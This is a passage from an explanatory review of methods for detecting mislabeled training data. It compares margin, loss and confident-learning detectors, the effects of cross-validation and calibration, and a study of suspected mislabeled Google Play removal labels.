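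The margin separates these two cases. For the wrong label, another class has a probability of 0.8, so the margin is ln(0.2 ÷ 0.8) = −1.4. For the correct label, the margin is ln(0.2 ÷ 0.1) = +0.7 if the most probable other class has a probability of 0.1.

Margins also did better than losses on the human errors in CIFAR-10 and on Clothing1M. Pickler and colleagues take this as a sign that real errors resemble pair flips. On Food-101N, however, mean probability did best, and they could not explain why.

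These tests also support the finding that human errors are harder to detect than uniform flips. On CIFAR-10, the margin of averaged probabilities missed 7% of uniform flips at a noise rate of 20% and 6% at a noise rate of 50%. With the same images and type of network, it missed 13% of human errors at a noise rate of 40%. It missed 23% of human errors at a noise rate of 9%, but part of that increase is expected because there are fewer errors and just as many difficult images to mistake for them.

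Pickler and colleagues recommend the margin of averaged probabilities when the user doesn't know what kind of errors to expect. They describe it as close to the best in all 17 settings, but that overstates its performance on the tabular data. On the fetal heart measurements, the margin missed 31% of the errors, while the best version of CTRL, which clusters the items of each class by their loss curves, missed 21%. But another version of CTRL missed 53% of the uniform flips in CIFAR-100, so CTRL is a risky choice for someone who can't check the result.

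Confident learning did poorly in most settings, particularly with pair flips, where its theory also tolerates the least error. The test required a fixed number of flagged items, which may be unfair to a method that sets its own cutoff, so Pickler and colleagues repeated the comparison using the number that confident learning had flagged. On Food-101N, confident learning with its default cutoff missed 68% of the errors, while taking the same number of items from the top of the averaged-probability ranking missed 40%. On Clothing1M, the figures were 52% and 50%.

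The averaged score still uses more information in this comparison, since it draws on every epoch and confident learning draws on one. Prune by class missed slightly fewer of the uniform flips in CIFAR-100 than the logit margin, another single-epoch score, but more than twice as many of the pair flips.

### Whether cross-validation helps

Klie and colleagues recommend cross-validation because many of the methods they compared found far fewer errors without it. The recall of plain disagreement fell by between 17 and 82 percentage points on eight of the nine datasets, with the largest drop on the film-review sentences. Its precision usually rose, because a model that has memorised most of the labels disagrees with few of them. The share of errors that self-confidence placed in the top tenth of its ranking also fell, by an average of 21 points, so the cutoff was not the only problem.

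Pickler and colleagues found nearly the opposite. The logit margin at the last epoch missed fewer errors with in-sample predictions than with cross-validation in 13 of the 17 settings, though one of those 13 was almost a tie. The mean logit margin did so in 16. On CIFAR-100 with pair flips, the last-epoch margin missed 30% of the errors with in-sample predictions and 47% with cross-validation.

The difference probably has much to do with when training stopped. Pickler and colleagues tuned training for each dataset and chose the number of epochs that gave the best held-out accuracy, which usually meant stopping before the network had memorised many errors. Klie and colleagues mostly kept default settings and made their in-sample predictions after training finished.

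Three of the tabular datasets support this explanation. The networks had memorised many wrong labels in the fetal heart, human movement and mushroom data despite the tuning. Cross-validation helped the last-epoch margin on these datasets, for example lowering its missed share on the movement data from 32% to 26%. Choosing a better epoch helped much more. When checked labels for 5% of the items guided the choice, the loss's missed share on the movement data fell from 33% to 5%.

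Averaging over epochs gives similar protection without any checked labels. On the same three datasets, the in-sample mean margin missed fewer errors than the cross-validated one. In the text study by Klie and colleagues, the in-sample mean probability beat cross-validated self-confidence on two of the three whole-text datasets but lost on all six datasets with labels for words or phrases. They suggest the in-sample score for users who can't do ten training runs.

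These explanations cover why in-sample predictions can be good enough, but not why cross-validation made the results worse. Pickler and colleagues offer two reasons, neither of which they tested. Each model trains on less data, which may make it weaker. The models may also differ in how confident they are, so that items from one part of the data are overrepresented at the top of the combined ranking.

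A third reason may be that how soon a network fits a label is evidence about whether the label is correct, and a model that never trains on the item can't provide that evidence.

The studies also used different data and models. Klie and colleagues mostly used pre-trained language models on text, while Pickler and colleagues used no text and trained networks on each dataset alone. Nobody has yet repeated the text comparison with carefully chosen points to stop training. Until someone does, a sensible check is to compare a model's agreement with the labels it trained on and with labels it hasn't seen. If agreement is much higher on the training labels, the model has memorised labels, and in-sample predictions from the end of training are unsafe to use.

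### Calibrating the probabilities

A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the labels it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct. Many neural networks are overconfident. Calibration adjusts the probabilities after training, using labelled items that the model didn't train on. Platt scaling, a common method, multiplies the raw score by one number, adds another, and turns the result into a probability.

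This can change a ranking when the model is less confident about one class than another. Suppose a spam filter gives one message a spam probability of 0.30 and another 0.60. The first is correctly labeled "spam", so its self-confidence is 0.30. The second is wrongly labeled "legitimate", so its self-confidence is 0.40, and the correct label looks more suspicious.

If the filter underestimates the probability of spam and calibration corrects this by adding 2 to the raw scores, the spam probabilities become 0.76 and 0.92. The self-confidence of the correct label rises to 0.76, and that of the wrong label falls to 0.08.

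Klie and colleagues tried Platt scaling with four detectors on each of their three types of task. It raised the F1 of confident learning by up to ten points on names and phrases, but it also lowered F1 in many cases. Only two of the 12 combinations of detector and task showed a statistically significant improvement. With 12 tests, one such result could easily arise by chance, and only the gain for self-confidence on names and phrases would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

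*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, from November 2025, is more positive. It covers 19 text and tabular datasets whose labels came from simple rules, such as labeling a film review positive if it contains the word "pleasant". This benchmark was introduced in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024), which also tested detectors with purely random errors.

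The 2025 study calibrated the models behind four detectors, removed the most suspicious items and trained a new classifier on the rest. It tried two calibration methods and made 152 comparisons with the uncalibrated versions. The new classifier's test loss was lower with calibration in 110 of them, equal in 23 and higher in 19.

The gain varied greatly between datasets. On the Amazon reviews, calibrating the mean-margin detector raised the final classifier's accuracy, averaged over the classes, from 67% to 85%. On a dataset about tennis, calibration made no difference, but even perfect filtering would hardly have helped there.

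Calibration also made the detectors less likely to reject labels from rare classes. In a set of text messages that were 90% legitimate, the five most suspicious labels before calibration were all "spam", and three of them were correct. After calibration, the top five included two spam messages mislabeled "legitimate".

The study measured how well the final classifier worked, not how many wrong labels the detectors found. A detector could do well on this measure by keeping useful examples of rare classes while leaving many errors in place. Choosing how much data to remove also relied on a validation set with correct labels, which users often don't have.

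Calibration also depended on correct labels. A few dozen were enough to help, and the benefit levelled off after a few hundred. When the calibration set contained the same kinds of errors as the training data, the calibrated detectors did about as well as the uncalibrated ones. These results don't support the paper's claim that calibration is consistently beneficial whatever the noise in the calibration set.

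### Suspicious labels for 870,514 apps

A detector that picks out unusual labels may still not help the model that uses the data. In *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (2026) studied a dataset for predicting which apps Google will remove from its store. An app is labeled "removed" if it was in the store at a first observation and gone at a second, and "stable" if it was still there. The label doesn't record why an app disappeared, so a "removed" app may be a harmless one that its developer withdrew. A "stable" app may be spam that nobody has caught yet.

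The researchers ran three detectors on all 870,514 apps:

- An isolation forest splits the data repeatedly at random values of random features. It flags apps that a few splits are enough to separate from others with the same label. The researchers set it to flag 5% of them.
- A neighbour vote uses each app's five nearest neighbours.
- A disagreement check uses the cross-validated predictions of a simple linear classifier.

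They then removed the flagged apps from the training data and trained the prediction model again. The test data stayed the same.

| Apps removed from training | Flagged in the whole dataset | ROC AUC of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.791 |
| Isolation forest | 43,527 | 0.788 |
| Neighbour vote | 232,125 | 0.785 |
| Disagreement check | 264,694 | 0.768 |
| Flagged by all three | 7,598 | 0.790 |
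| Flagged by at least one | 392,954 | 0.769 |

At least one detector flagged 45% of the apps, but all three agreed on fewer than 1%. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues treat those 7,598 apps as the strongest candidates for wrong labels. However, the isolation forest adds little evidence, because it flagged 5.9% of the 129,284 apps that the other two detectors agreed on, barely more than the 5% it flagged among all apps.

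No removal improved the model, and neither did reversing the labels of the apps that all three detectors had flagged. According to the researchers, the apps on which the detectors agree are too few to affect the overall result, even if all of those apps are mislabeled. They add that the larger groups include many difficult apps with correct labels, which the model needs to learn where the boundary between the classes lies.

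Perhaps most importantly, the test labels have the same fault as the training labels. The test measures whether a model can predict that an app will disappear, and the flagged labels record disappearance correctly. A model that had learned to predict policy violations instead would be marked wrong on every harmless app that a developer withdrew. By contrast, Li and colleagues, whose classifiers improved when they removed flagged images, measured accuracy against clean test labels.

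To find out whether the flagged labels were wrong, the researchers trained a model only on apps that all three detectors had flagged. Its ROC AUC on the test data was 0.25, far below the 0.5 of random guessing, so it had learned the reverse of the usual pattern. They call this their strongest evidence of systematic errors, but selecting apps this way would produce the same pattern even if all the labels were right. Suppose 70% of apps without recent updates disappear and 30% stay. The disagreement check flags the 30% that stayed, and a model trained on those alone learns that apps without recent updates stay.

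A comparison with two malware scanners provides more independent evidence. Among removed apps that both scanners labeled malicious, the share that all three detectors flagged was as low as 0.43 times the share among removed apps in general. This is consistent with many of the flagged apps having been removed for harmless reasons, though malicious apps may also just look more like typical removed ones. For stable apps, the scanners provided no useful evidence once the researchers adjusted for the apps' age.

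Dobles Montalvan and colleagues propose building a corrected test set by having people review a sample of the flagged apps. The reviewers would need evidence of why each app disappeared, which the dataset doesn't contain.
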